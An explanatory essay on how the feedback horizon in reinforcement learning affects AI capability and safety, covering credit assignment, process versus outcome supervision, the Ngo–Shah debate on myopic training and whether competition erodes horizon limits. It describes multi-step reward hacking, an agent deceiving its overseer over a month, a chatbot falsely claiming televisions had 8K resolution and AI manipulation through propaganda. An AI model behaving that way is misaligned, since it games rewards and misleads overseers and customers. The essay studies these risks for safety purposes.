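# Short Feedback Horizons in AI Training: What They Cost in Capability and Whether They Survive Competition

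## What a feedback horizon is and why its length matters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. A training program gives each of the agent's actions a numerical reward and adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. AI companies use the method to make language models better at mathematics and code, and increasingly to turn them into agents that browse the web, write software and carry out long tasks. The feedback horizon of such training is how long after an action events can still affect its reward. The horizon is close to zero if someone scores each action immediately, and can be a year if the score depends on the annual accounts.

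Developers choose this length and can cap it. Some safety researchers favour such a cap, called a horizon limit, because an agent that is never rewarded for distant events has less reason to scheme to bring them about. Others worry that the agent will be worse at work whose value shows only after months or years.

### How a late reward reaches an early action

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In a language model the policy is the network itself, which gives a probability to every possible next scrap of text. Training lets the agent attempt a task from start to finish (one complete attempt is a rollout) and then nudges those probabilities. The usual target is the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step onward:

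G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9 per month, a reward eighteen months away counts for about 15% of its full value, so a large enough reward at that point would still affect decisions in the first month. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for training on short horizons, describes a version of a cutoff, which counts the agent's rewards over a fixed number of coming steps and ignores any after that. Only a cutoff is a horizon limit in the strict sense, because discounting with γ above 0 still gives later rewards some weight.

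Whenever the return includes later rewards, training has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result, a problem called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each ultimate success. Real feedback tends to be late and noisy, with few clues about causes, which makes it hard to tell a good decision from a lucky one. In the survey's simplest illustration, an agent in a small maze chooses between two actions at every square, but the first choice alone determines whether it reaches the reward. Nobody could know that from a single rollout, because the later choices also preceded the result and look just as responsible.

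The crudest solution is to spread the final reward evenly over everything the agent did. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, does this by running a batch of attempts at the same problem and comparing each attempt's reward with the batch average. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed, and success pays 1. The average is 0.25, so training makes every word of the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every word of the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 (leaving aside a rescaling step). Good moves in a failed attempt are therefore discouraged as much as the bad ones. These errors average out over enough attempts, because good moves appear more often in successes, but the number of attempts needed grows with the number of moves.

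That number has grown a lot. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a typical reasoning attempt at 500 to more than 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Agents now work through 10 to 100 or more turns, each with a call to the model and a response from the outside world, and the total often exceeds 100,000 tokens. When an attempt that long fails, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit more accurately, all published since January 2024, so researchers are working on the problem but haven't solved it.

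Another approach, much older than language models, is to learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from each situation. If a chess program's estimate of its winning chances drops from 60% to 20% after a move, training can discourage that move at once instead of waiting thirty moves for the defeat. Training adjusts each estimate toward the next one and the last estimate toward the actual result, so over many games information about the result reaches the earlier positions that led to it. The horizon is still the whole game because the estimates predict the final result and training corrects them against it, though the immediate feedback makes this easy to mistake for short-horizon training.

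### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

Task length is how long the work takes, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. The delay before value shows is the time until anyone can tell whether the work was worth doing. The feedback horizon is how far back in time training passes a reward from the event that produced it.

The length of a task often differs from the length of its feedback horizon. A memo on vaccination policy might take an afternoon to write and ten years to prove right or wrong. A mathematical proof might take months to write, but a proof-checking program can then check it in minutes. An agent can work for weeks even if its developers only scored its steps one at a time during training, much as a model that learned by predicting the next word can write a coherent page. So we can't infer what feedback horizon developers used from the fact that their agents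 now complete longer tasks.

### An eighteen-month product programme

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of an eighteen-month programme to design, build and launch a new product. In month three, the agent has to decide whether to spend six weeks rebuilding the payment system before adding more features. The rebuild would delay the rest of the programme. It would help around month twelve, but only if many customers arrive and the old system would have failed under the load.

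Under next-step approval, an overseer (a person, another model, or both together) reads the proposal before anyone acts on it and rates how useful the rebuild will be. This is called foresight approval. The reward arrives the same day, and later events can't change it. A good overseer will think about month twelve, so the training does not have to produce a short-sighted manager. But the reward reflects only the long-term effects that the overseer predicts.

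The company could instead reward monthly milestones, such as a working prototype in month four or a hundred paying testers by month nine. How often these progress rewards arrive and how far back they count toward earlier actions are separate design choices. If training credits each month's actions only with that month's milestone, the horizon is a month at most, and the rebuild looks like pure loss. If training adds up the rewards for all eighteen milestones, the horizon is the full eighteen months even though a reward arrives every month, and gains in month twelve can make up for what the rebuild lost in month three.

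Final profit is the clearest example of outcome feedback, which is reward based on what happened after the agent acted. It is a single number that arrives in month eighteen and reflects not only the rebuild but also thousands of other decisions, a competitor's prices and the state of the economy. Its great advantage is that if the rebuild was wise for a reason no overseer had thought of, the profit will still include the benefit.

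### From supervising process to supervising outcomes

Researchers usually place these schemes on a range from process to outcomes. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Ought, the group behind the AI research assistant Elicit, illustrates the range with an AI adviser on trades, product launches and hiring, which is close to the product programme example. At the outcome end, developers train the adviser on business returns, so it learns whatever looks good in hindsight. At the process end, the adviser imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor helped by AI tools. In between, the adviser sticks to actions that people would have chosen in advance, but uses predicted long-term results to pick among those that look about equally good. Ought expects most real systems to fall somewhere in the middle.

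In an early direct comparison, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on grade-school math problems with different kinds of feedback. In one version, a reward model scored whole solutions by predicting whether the final answer would be correct. In another, a reward model trained on human annotations judged whether the steps so far were correct. This second version treated each step as a separate attempt, so the feedback horizon was one step. The training procedure sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there.

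Step-by-step training worked almost as well as whole-solution scoring. It left 12.9% of final answers wrong, against 12.7%, and the reasoning behind its correct answers contained a mistake in 3.8% of cases, against 3.4%, a difference well within the noise. Models rewarded only for the final answer, with only a handful of worked examples to start from, had faulty reasoning behind at least 12.4% of their correct answers. So a correct answer can rest on faulty reasoning, and a very short horizon need not produce a weak model. It is unclear how far this carries over to the product programme. The problems took fifteen steps at most, and the annotators had a correct solution in front of them while they judged, which nobody has for an eighteen-month product launch.

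Farquhar and colleagues credit the idea of training on approval to "Approval-directed agents", a 2014 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano imagined an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences. Long-term consequences therefore still influence what Arthur does, but through Hugh's judgement rather than through a goal of Arthur's own.

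Christiano hoped that such an agent would fail gently. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work, which Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it has a motive to hide the error. Christiano also acknowledged that the quality of decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less able, since Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which are not always good.

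### Cheaper, safer, weaker

Both supporters and critics of short horizons tend to say that short-horizon feedback is cheaper to collect and makes an agent safer but weaker at long-range work.

In the product programme, one rollout scored on final profit takes a year and a half, and a batch of eight requires eight companies in roughly the same position. An overseer could rate a stack of proposals in a day. Ought describes outcome data for long-range planning and forecasting as "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. However, good approval also takes resources, particularly if the overseer commissions research before giving a rating.

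The main safety concern is reward hacking, which is getting high reward in a way the designer did not want. An agent that wins approval for a weak plan by leaving the plan's main fault out of the proposal has hacked its reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this from multi-step reward hacking, where at least two actions are needed for the high reward and neither is enough alone. Suppose that in month two the agent changes the rule for when a sale counts as revenue, and in month seventeen it signs up hundreds of customers on contracts that they can cancel in month nineteen. The rule change earns nothing by itself, and the contracts would have earned nothing under the old rule. Together they produce a large final profit, and training on that profit reinforces both. Under next-step approval, the rule change has to look like a good idea to the overseer in month two, on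 its own merits, and nothing that happens in month seventeen can add to its reward, so the agent has no incentive to lay the groundwork. Next-step approval does not prevent the single-step hack, and an agent may also have picked up bad habits from other parts of its training.

The loss of strength is the least certain of the three. Christiano's limit suggests that there will be some loss wherever outcomes contain lessons that the overseer cannot foresee, and the maths experiment suggests that the loss can be close to zero where the overseer judges well. A useful measure is the capability cost, which is the performance lost by using a horizon limit instead of the best unrestricted training for the same money. Spending is held equal because it can change the result. If approval is far cheaper than waiting for profits, the company can buy much more of it, and some or all of the loss may disappear.

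Developers may not keep a limit on the feedback horizon if it makes their product weaker. The developer who accepts the limit bears any remaining loss in capability, while much of the added safety goes to everyone else. Christiano has argued that safe methods must perform about as well as the unsafe ones they replace, or competition will favour the unsafe ones. A company choosing an agent to run its product programme will see how much profit rival agents make long before it sees any evidence of scheming.

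## The view that competition will push developers to long outcome training

The argument that competition will defeat horizon limits has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some valuable work shows its worth only long after someone does it.
2. An overseer who has to predict the results of such work trains a weaker agent than one who sees them.
3. Customers notice the difference and choose the stronger agent.
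4. Much of the safety that a horizon limit provides goes to people other than the developer and its customers.
5. So developers will drop the limit.

All four premises are empirical, and the conclusion depends on how large the effects are as well as whether they exist. Even if every premise is true, a developer will keep the limit if it saves more on feedback than it loses in sales.

Few people would deny the first premise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems will scheme against their developers, expects strong incentives to train them toward goals such as maximising a company's profit over the next year. It is less clear how common such work is. A bug that crashes a program shows up in the first test, while a badly designed payment system may take a year to fail. The premise would no longer support the argument if, for most of the work customers pay for, ranking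 decisions by early signs, such as a review after one week, gave almost the same order as ranking them by their eventual results. A company could check this against its records of old projects.

### Predicting the result or waiting for it

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended the second premise in "Arguments against myopic training" (2020). Myopic training is his term for training with a horizon of one step, as in next-step approval. Ngo argued that the overseer must then foresee all the methods the agent is supposed to learn, and so must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. With outcome feedback, the overseer only has to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which actions produced it.

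Ngo's example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. A few lines of code can determine who won a game of Go, and that result was enough of a reward to train on. He thought the program would have arrived years or decades later if DeepMind had first needed someone to explain the merits of each move.

A more ordinary example is an agent that sends an email. Under myopic training, the overseer has to decide at once whether the email was good. With long outcome training, the overseer can instead give a reward of zero at first and a high or low reward when the reply arrives. Credit assignment then attributes that reward to the email. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or an idea for a start-up after someone has tried it.

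Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo in the discussion below the essay. He agreed that approval is a significant handicap if people could otherwise specify the right reward. But he argued that someone has to predict outcomes in any case, because nobody can wait a hundred years to reward a single action. If the agent predicts them, its developers have to trust it to choose what they would consider good, and they don't know how to ensure that. So the overseer has to predict them, possibly with the agent's help.

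Ngo had already conceded that feedback on plans that take years or decades will have to include predictions, whatever the training method. He also expected many consequences to show within minutes, as when an agent takes a wrong turn and has to go back. So the two disagree mainly about horizons from weeks to a few years, which include the eighteen-month product programme.

Ngo expected developers to cover much of that range by simulation, where rollouts use few resources, and then to continue training deployed agents on results that arrive a week or a month later. Simulation works well for Go because the rules are known exactly. A simulated product launch is only as accurate as its model of the customers, so whoever builds the simulator still has to predict how they will respond.

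In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots built on small open language models. Throughout training, a larger language model played the customers, each of whom had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the products' specifications, but the customer could not. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings made at the end of the conversation, and the other learned from ratings made after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the requirement.

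The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the chatbots and scored what they bought. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the required feature. If it had the feature, it scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0. People advised by the first chatbot averaged −0.16, worse than buying nothing, and the regret rate was 64%. With the second chatbot, the average was 0.43 and the regret rate was 23%. In one example from the training runs, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

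This is weaker support for the second premise than it appears from the numbers. The rater who gave immediate feedback was a customer who couldn't check the specifications. An overseer who had them would have caught the false claim immediately. Training also didn't wait for a real result. The better chatbot learned from a simulated one, which was a prediction by a model that never saw the chatbot's sales talk. So the experiment mostly compares a badly informed prediction with a well-informed one.

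A proper test would train two agents on work whose results take months to appear, one on a well-equipped overseer's forecasts and the other on the real results, with the same money spent on each. If the two agents then did equally well, the premise would be false for that kind of work. DeepMind found that scoring each step and scoring the whole solution worked almost equally well on school maths problems, which is some evidence against the premise, but only for short problems with known answers. In principle, the agent trained on forecasts could even do better, since real results are partly luck.

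### Semi-myopia and the value of hindsight

Shah also pointed out that an overseer can let the agent finish a stretch of work and see what happened before rating each action separately. Ngo calls this semi-myopia. The training program still treats each action on its own and doesn't add up ratings over time, but the ratings reflect actual consequences. In the email example, the overseer waits for the reply before rating the email. Ngo thought the idea was worth exploring and agreed that it recovers some of the lost performance.

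It also gives up some of the safety. Suppose the agent spends a month making its work look more successful than it is. An overseer who reviews the month and is fooled will approve of every action that contributed to the deception, and training will reinforce those actions, just as a large reward at the end would. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a given number of actions should rate the agent's actions before it has taken that many.

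The feedback horizon is in effect how long a developer waits before rating. A developer under pressure can therefore loosen its limit gradually, by waiting a little longer each time a rival gets ahead.

Ngo used some mathematics to argue that approval and reward are closer than they look. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Then define a reward

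R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. An agent that maximises the total of these rewards over the whole task, discounted by γ, will choose the same actions as one that simply picks whatever the overseer approves of most. If the overseer gives the rebuild 7 out of 10, the best action available afterwards would get 6, and γ is 0.9, then the rebuild earns 7 − 5.4 = 1.6. The agent collects the remaining 5.4 through what it does later.

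Shah asked why anyone would want to make this conversion. The overseer has already solved the credit assignment problem by giving an approval rating, and the conversion forces the agent to solve it again. Ngo accepted that the conversion alone makes training worse. It helps only if the overseer later notices that an earlier rating was wrong and adds a reward to correct it. For instance, the overseer might see in month twelve that few customers ever arrived, and penalise the agent for a rebuild that looked wise in month three.

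On this account, the benefit of a longer horizon is that later events can correct the overseer's judgment. If events rarely change a good overseer's mind, a developer gains very little by dropping the horizon limit. If they often do, the agent learns from each surprise, and a rival with a horizon limit cannot learn the same things from approval alone.

### An overseer stronger than the agent

Shah's main answer to Ngo was that the overseer can be more than a person working alone. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and the judge and one debater together oversee the other debater. Iterated amplification builds a strong overseer by letting a person split a hard judgement among many copies of an AI system. These overseers are too slow to do the work themselves, so developers use them to train a faster agent. The agent can exceed any human without exceeding its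 overseer, and it can come up with new strategies as long as the overseer could have found them given enough time.

Shah conceded that this stops working once the agent is more capable than its overseer, since the overseer would then probably have to judge by consequences. Ngo accepted the setup but expected that a judge in a debate about what to do would benefit greatly from seeing how earlier actions turned out. They agreed that they differed over how a strong overseer could recognise good actions. Shah thought it could do so without estimating their consequences, much as people rely on habits and rules of thumb, while Ngo thought that for ambitious tasks it would ultimately have to estimate them.

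If Ngo is right about that, a horizon limit faces a dilemma. He gave the example of an agent that writes bestselling novels, whose developers allow it only one paragraph per step so that it can't manipulate anyone. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. Suppose the agent plans to fill the book with propaganda for AI. If the overseer's prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, reading the prediction may sway the overseer just as the book would have. A prediction too vague to do that is also too vague for work in which details matter months later, such as choosing the nuts and bolts of a rocket. Ngo therefore argued that an overseer good enough to train a competitive agent is exposed to the manipulation that the limit was meant to prevent.

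Ngo thought it possible but unlikely that an overseer's predictions would be good enough for rockets but too coarse for propaganda. The dilemma seems too strict for much ordinary work. For example, an editor can often tell that an opening chapter is promising without imagining every sentence in the rest of the book.

In a related example from Carlsmith, someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes one step at a time, aiming only for a high immediate rating. If the person can recognise good steps, even without being able to invent them, the system's best way to earn high ratings is to propose steps that really lead to the money. Recognising a good step is often easier than inventing one, though not always, as Christiano's chess example shows. Carlsmith grants that such methods may still lose out to training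 directly on long-term results.

### Tools and agents

A similar argument about competition predates the debate over myopic training. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could take the form of tools. A tool works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, and a person decides whether to act, whereas an agent takes the action itself. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, argues that a world restricted to tools would be an unstable equilibrium, because anyone who switched to agents would overtake those who didn't.

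The first of Gwern's two reasons is that people become the bottleneck. If human checks take up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the speed of the process. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

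The second reason is that agents should be better at learning, because they can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool wherever it has enough data to learn when acting helps, since it can always behave like a tool by only answering. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to remain.

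*Tools want to become agents*, a blog post, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. It argues that for almost any goal, the most effective plan a capable tool could find might be for its owner to turn it into an agent. In the discussion that followed, a reader asked how to keep people from doing this gradually, when each change seems like a good idea at the time.

However, tools and agents differ in who acts, not in how far back rewards count toward earlier actions. An agent trained entirely on next-step approval can work alone after training, with no overseer to slow it down, so the bottleneck argument mostly doesn't apply to horizon limits. Gwern's proof applies better, because a developer who may use any horizon can always choose a short one, so lifting the limit never makes the best available agent worse. But the proof doesn't show whether a long horizon would make that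 agent any better.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, commenting as boazbarak, replied that tools and agents are a matter of specialization more than competition. He argued that most of an agent's intelligence comes from an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. He did not dispute that agents are useful or that companies will build them, and he did not insist on keeping people in the loop. In a post on the blog Windows on Theory (2023), he compared the text predictor to a forklift, which has great strength but needs a driver, and said that reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning supply the driver. He estimated that more than 99.9% of the computation went into training the text predictor, with a trillion or more small adjustments to the network, compared with fewer than a million in fine-tuning. Nobody could make trillions of adjustments, he argued, if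 the model had to act and wait for a reward each time.

If this estimate is right, a horizon limit leaves most of an agent's intelligence intact, because it applies only to the later stage of training. But the estimate dates from 2023, before developers trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. Customers also pay for usefulness, and on that point Barak agrees with Gwern. He notes that fine-tuning makes a huge difference to how useful a model is, and that small, well-tuned models can compete with models ten times their size. So a small share of the computation could still determine which model customers choose.

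### Whether customers would notice

In the shopping experiment, people rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation. The one that gave worse advice scored 3.74 out of 5, and the other scored 3.69. After participants learned whether they had bought a suitable product, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71.

Those participants found out within the same session. A company that hires an agent for its product programme would have to wait eighteen months, and even then it would not know what a rival agent could have earned in the same market. This is a problem for the competitive argument, because its first and third premises are hard to satisfy together. The longer some work takes to show its value, the more an agent might gain from outcome feedback, but the harder it is for a customer to see the gain. Customers with hundreds of similar projects,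 such as investment firms and large retailers, could average out the luck and compare agents. A small company would probably choose by price, speed and a short trial.

Sales records could show whether the third premise is true. It would be false if customers kept choosing agents on first impressions and agents with better results after a year won no more business than others. Competition would then reward agents that look good early, whether or not developers had used long outcome training.

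### Who would keep the limit in place

The fourth premise assumes that a horizon limit makes agents safer, which Ngo doubted. In Shah's view, a small mistake in approval rarely encourages a disaster, whereas one in a reward for results can. He mentioned a well-known agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles for points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action would not have approved. Ngo answered that an overseer who notices such behaviour could correct a reward just as easily, and that approval based on expected results brings back the same incentives. If Ngo is right, dropping the limit adds little risk for the developer or anyone else, and the conclusion follows even more easily.

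Ought favours supervising process but accepts that competition favours training on outcomes. If engineers start with a system of separate, understandable parts, they can almost always improve its score on any one measure by training all the parts together on the final result. After that, nobody can say what each part does on its own. Image recognition and language processing both made this shift. Ought hoped that systems of separate parts could still sustain themselves, with an evaluator that keeps checking whether each part has a clear role that makes sense apart from the overall goal.

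Ivan Vendrov asked why the maintainers of such a system would add that check. He argued that in any real deployment they would be under strong pressure to optimise the whole system end to end for the result. In the product programme, the company might start with separate agents for design, pricing and marketing, each judged on the quality of its own work. Once the quarterly figures disappoint, someone will propose training all three on profit.

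One reply to Vendrov was that maintainers have a selfish reason to resist tuning a system only for results. Such a system may behave badly when conditions change, and owners who don't understand how it works will struggle to see the failure coming. If so, the developer gets part of the safety benefit. Vendrov was not sure that building a system from separate parts would help. He thought he could predict the failures of a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code.

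How much of the benefit reaches other people probably depends on the kind of failure. If an agent inflates its revenue figures, it harms its customer first, and that customer might pay for a safer agent. But an agent that escapes human control also harms people who aren't customers. The fourth premise would be wrong if failures of the first kind made up most of the risk, or if liability law made developers pay for the second kind. Evidence against the premise would include customers or insurers offering better terms for agents trained under a horizon limit.

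Even if all four premises hold, competition might still favour short horizons for reasons of cost. Vendrov himself suggested that a robotic arm could use a general vision network and a general movement network instead of one network trained for the whole task. Separate parts are cheaper when many products can share them. Barak suspected that as horizons grow, the gains from training shrink quickly while the cost rises, so the most economical horizon could stay fairly short for a long time. In a June 2026 interview, Shah said that developers were running reinforcement learning over periods of at most a week. That fits Barak's guess, but it would also fit horizons that are growing steadily and are not yet very long. The clearest evidence against the view that competition will push developers to long outcome training would be a leading developer that kept a horizon limit for years while rivals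 sold agents trained on much later results.

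## The view that short-horizon systems can keep up

People who expect short-horizon systems to stay competitive have three reasons. Some think skill at long-range strategy is worth little because the future is too hard to predict. Others think it is worth a lot, but that agents can acquire it through short-horizon training. Still others think nobody can train it directly, because results come too late or too rarely to learn from.

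If long-range strategy is worth little, a horizon limit will never sacrifice much capability. If developers merely lack data for long-horizon training, the limit will sacrifice little only until one of them finds some. Until then, it also does little for safety, because it forbids training that nobody can do.

### Work that leaves no outcome data

Machine learning works best where feedback is fast, as in keeping people watching videos, persuading someone in a short conversation or predicting the next thirty minutes. Ought wanted AI to help with work that lacks such feedback, including policy, long-range forecasting and AI safety research. Nobody can collect thousands of thirty-year results on the effects of vaccines, for example, so training on outcomes is of little use there, but a developer can start supervising the system's reasoning at once. For this kind of work, Ought considers supervising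 process both more capable and safer than training on outcomes.

People already trust some work before they see results. Ought's examples include the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists date the first stone tools from the sediment around them, though no one will ever be able to check the date directly.

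Ought also sketched a procedure for deciding whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system first establishes which supplement and what benefit the person has in mind. It then searches for papers, excludes studies with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and summarises the rest. If no studies are left, it relaxes the question and searches again. Someone can check each step in minutes, even if the supplements take years to have an effect.

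But people usually learned what a good process looks like from earlier outcomes. Telescope engineers had decades of spacecraft to learn from, including some that failed. Supervising process should therefore work best in fields with a long record of results, and product launches have a much longer one than AI policy. A reader of Ought's essay also worried that we don't have the right processes for models to follow and that a fixed procedure might limit their creativity.

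The argument is also strongest for very long tasks, where competition matters least. If no developer can get thirty-year results, no rival can train on them, and Ngo had conceded this for plans that take decades. An eighteen-month product programme is a harder case for Ought, because developers can get its results, though slowly and at high expense.

### Two ways to become entrenched

Ought expects whichever approach takes hold, process-based or end-to-end, to be hard to dislodge, and calls both attractors. End-to-end training is hard to undo because the resulting system has no separately meaningful parts to supervise. A process-based system would rely on its evaluator to reject any change that improves the overall results but leaves a part without a clear role.

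Ought admits that the evaluator can resist the pressure to train on outcomes only within its own system. It can't stop a rival from training another system end to end. The evaluator also needs a fairly sharp line between components that have a clear role and those that don't. If the line is blurry, a long series of small adjustments could cross it without any single one seeming objectionable.

In 2022 Ought thought process-based systems were still ahead in one sense, because most software used little machine learning, and only for small, separate steps such as ranking search results. But in vision and language, nobody knew how to make structured systems competitive on standard tests any more. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers tended to favor training on outcomes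 even where it worked worse. If so, a developer's choice of long outcome training is weak evidence that it performs better, since the developer could be choosing it out of habit.

### Finished work and long-range strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and his fellow computer scientist Ben Edelman mainly argue that AI is unlikely to escape human control, but they also make a bolder case for short-horizon systems than Ought's. They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits once it is finished, such as a piece of software, a bridge design or a scientific paper, from work such as a company's strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until the company has carried it out. They expect most of AI's power to come from the first kind.

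Barak and Edelman define short-term goals broadly enough to include winning a game of chess and picking stocks for next week's return. A long-term goal, for them, is something like maximising a company's value over the next decade. By this definition, an agent that spends three weeks on a program and is rewarded when the program passes its tests has a short-term goal, but its feedback horizon is three weeks. So even if they are right, their argument supports limiting the feedback horizon to weeks or months much better than it supports next-step approval.

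They accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they argue that humans would lose control only if such AIs were the only powerful ones in several key fields, leaving any company or country that used only short-term AI at a severe disadvantage. They doubt this would happen, because the long-term AI would be competing with people who have short-term AIs to help them. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm whose chief executive and staff are all AI.

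An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions, and a person decides. It has to explain how each suggestion would improve something people can measure, as in "sell this product at a loss to gain market share". An AI chief executive picks a whole strategy that pays off only if the firm sticks with it. The strategy has no short explanation, just as the only justification for sacrificing a queen in chess may be a huge tree of possible moves and replies. A board would have to trust the strategy blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so when people can't even agree on how good human chief executives are, and they see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

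In the product programme, the case for rebuilding the payment system can be stated in one sentence, so an adviser could present it. The AI chief executive has an advantage only if some valuable plans can't be explained in advance. It might, for example, recognise such plans through superhuman intuition. Barak and Edelman can't rule this out, but they find no support for it in the successes of deep learning. Chess programs have something similar in their value functions, but they learn from millions of complete games, and no company has millions of product launches to learn from.

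They also set out to answer a different question from the one about competition. Showing that long-term AI doesn't dominate is enough to show that AI won't take over, but developers will keep a horizon limit only if the advantage of long-term AI is too small for customers to care about. One reader suggested that long-term training might help only as much as 50% more computing power would, and that almost everyone would still use it unless enough people agreed that it was dangerous.

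### How much long-range skill is worth

Barak and Edelman base their doubts about grand strategy on how quickly predictions become less accurate as they look further ahead. Complex weather models are much more accurate than simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods until even the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. They think economic forecasting is similar. If so, extra intelligence helps most over intermediate periods, where prediction is difficult but still possible, and they expect AI to be most useful there.

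A critic replied that this misapplies chaos theory, which concerns systems that settle into a stable pattern, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have kept growing, the critic argued, so a planner who accumulates them can build a lasting advantage. Barak answered that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such growth almost as well as a complicated one. He said the rest is noise in the long run, and complicated rules are more sensitive to it. The critic found this argument suspect unless Barak could make it more rigorous.

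Both of them may be partly right. A company can prepare for month twelve without predicting it in detail, by keeping cash in reserve and building a payment system that would survive ten times the expected load. These steps can be very valuable, but they are simple enough for an overseer to approve in advance. Long-range skill could therefore be worth a lot without giving outcome training much advantage.

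Unpredictability also makes outcome feedback worse. If luck decides most of the profit in month eighteen, an agent trained on that profit learns slowly. Yet a developer with records of thousands of launches could average out the luck and discover, for instance, that rebuilding a payment system before launch usually raises later profit. The argument from unpredictability is therefore more convincing for rare decisions, such as mergers, than for decisions companies make every week.

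For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman used the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had compiled for several elite occupations.

| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
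| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

In Barak and Edelman's classification, executives and politicians make the longest-range decisions, but most of them score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and lawyers. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

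The table is weak evidence because it shows who gets each job, not who does it well. Medical schools select students largely on academic ability, while voters and boards also look for charisma, experience and connections, so doctors could outscore executives even if intelligence were equally useful in both jobs. Among the executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, and those who run the largest firms earn almost three times as much as those who run the smallest. That suggests intelligence helps with bigger decisions. One reader cited another analysis of the Swedish data, "Are CEOs Born Leaders?", which found that executives with higher scores ran larger companies and earned more, though the effect was modest.

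The classification is also doubtful. Another reader observed that many executives focus on the next quarter and many politicians on re-election, while some mathematicians work on programmes that take decades. And we can't learn much about a system far more capable than any person by comparing people with one another. Edelman, replying as benedelman, agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He added that even if smarter executives perform better, help from short-term AI might fully make up the difference.

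### Long-range skill from short training

Barak and Edelman also argue that training on distant rewards is hard for a mathematical reason. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after H steps, and at each step it has a probability p of reaching a dead end. The chance that an attempt produces any useful signal is then

(1 − p)^H

If each step has a 5% chance of failure, about 36% of twenty-step attempts succeed, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. Programs that learn chess can return to an earlier position and try another move, which real companies can't do.

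This obstacle shrinks as models improve. If the risk of failure falls to 0.5% per step, about 61% of hundred-step attempts succeed. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but they wrote this before reasoning models. Better models still don't shorten the wait for an eighteen-month result, so the lack of data may outlast the mathematical problem.

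They expect short-horizon training to supply most of an agent's abilities in any case, and experience on the job to add comparatively little, as in Barak's later forklift comparison. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year. A model that learns to predict a trillion tokens has therefore covered as much as that worker would in 500,000 years (they give five million, which is an arithmetic error).

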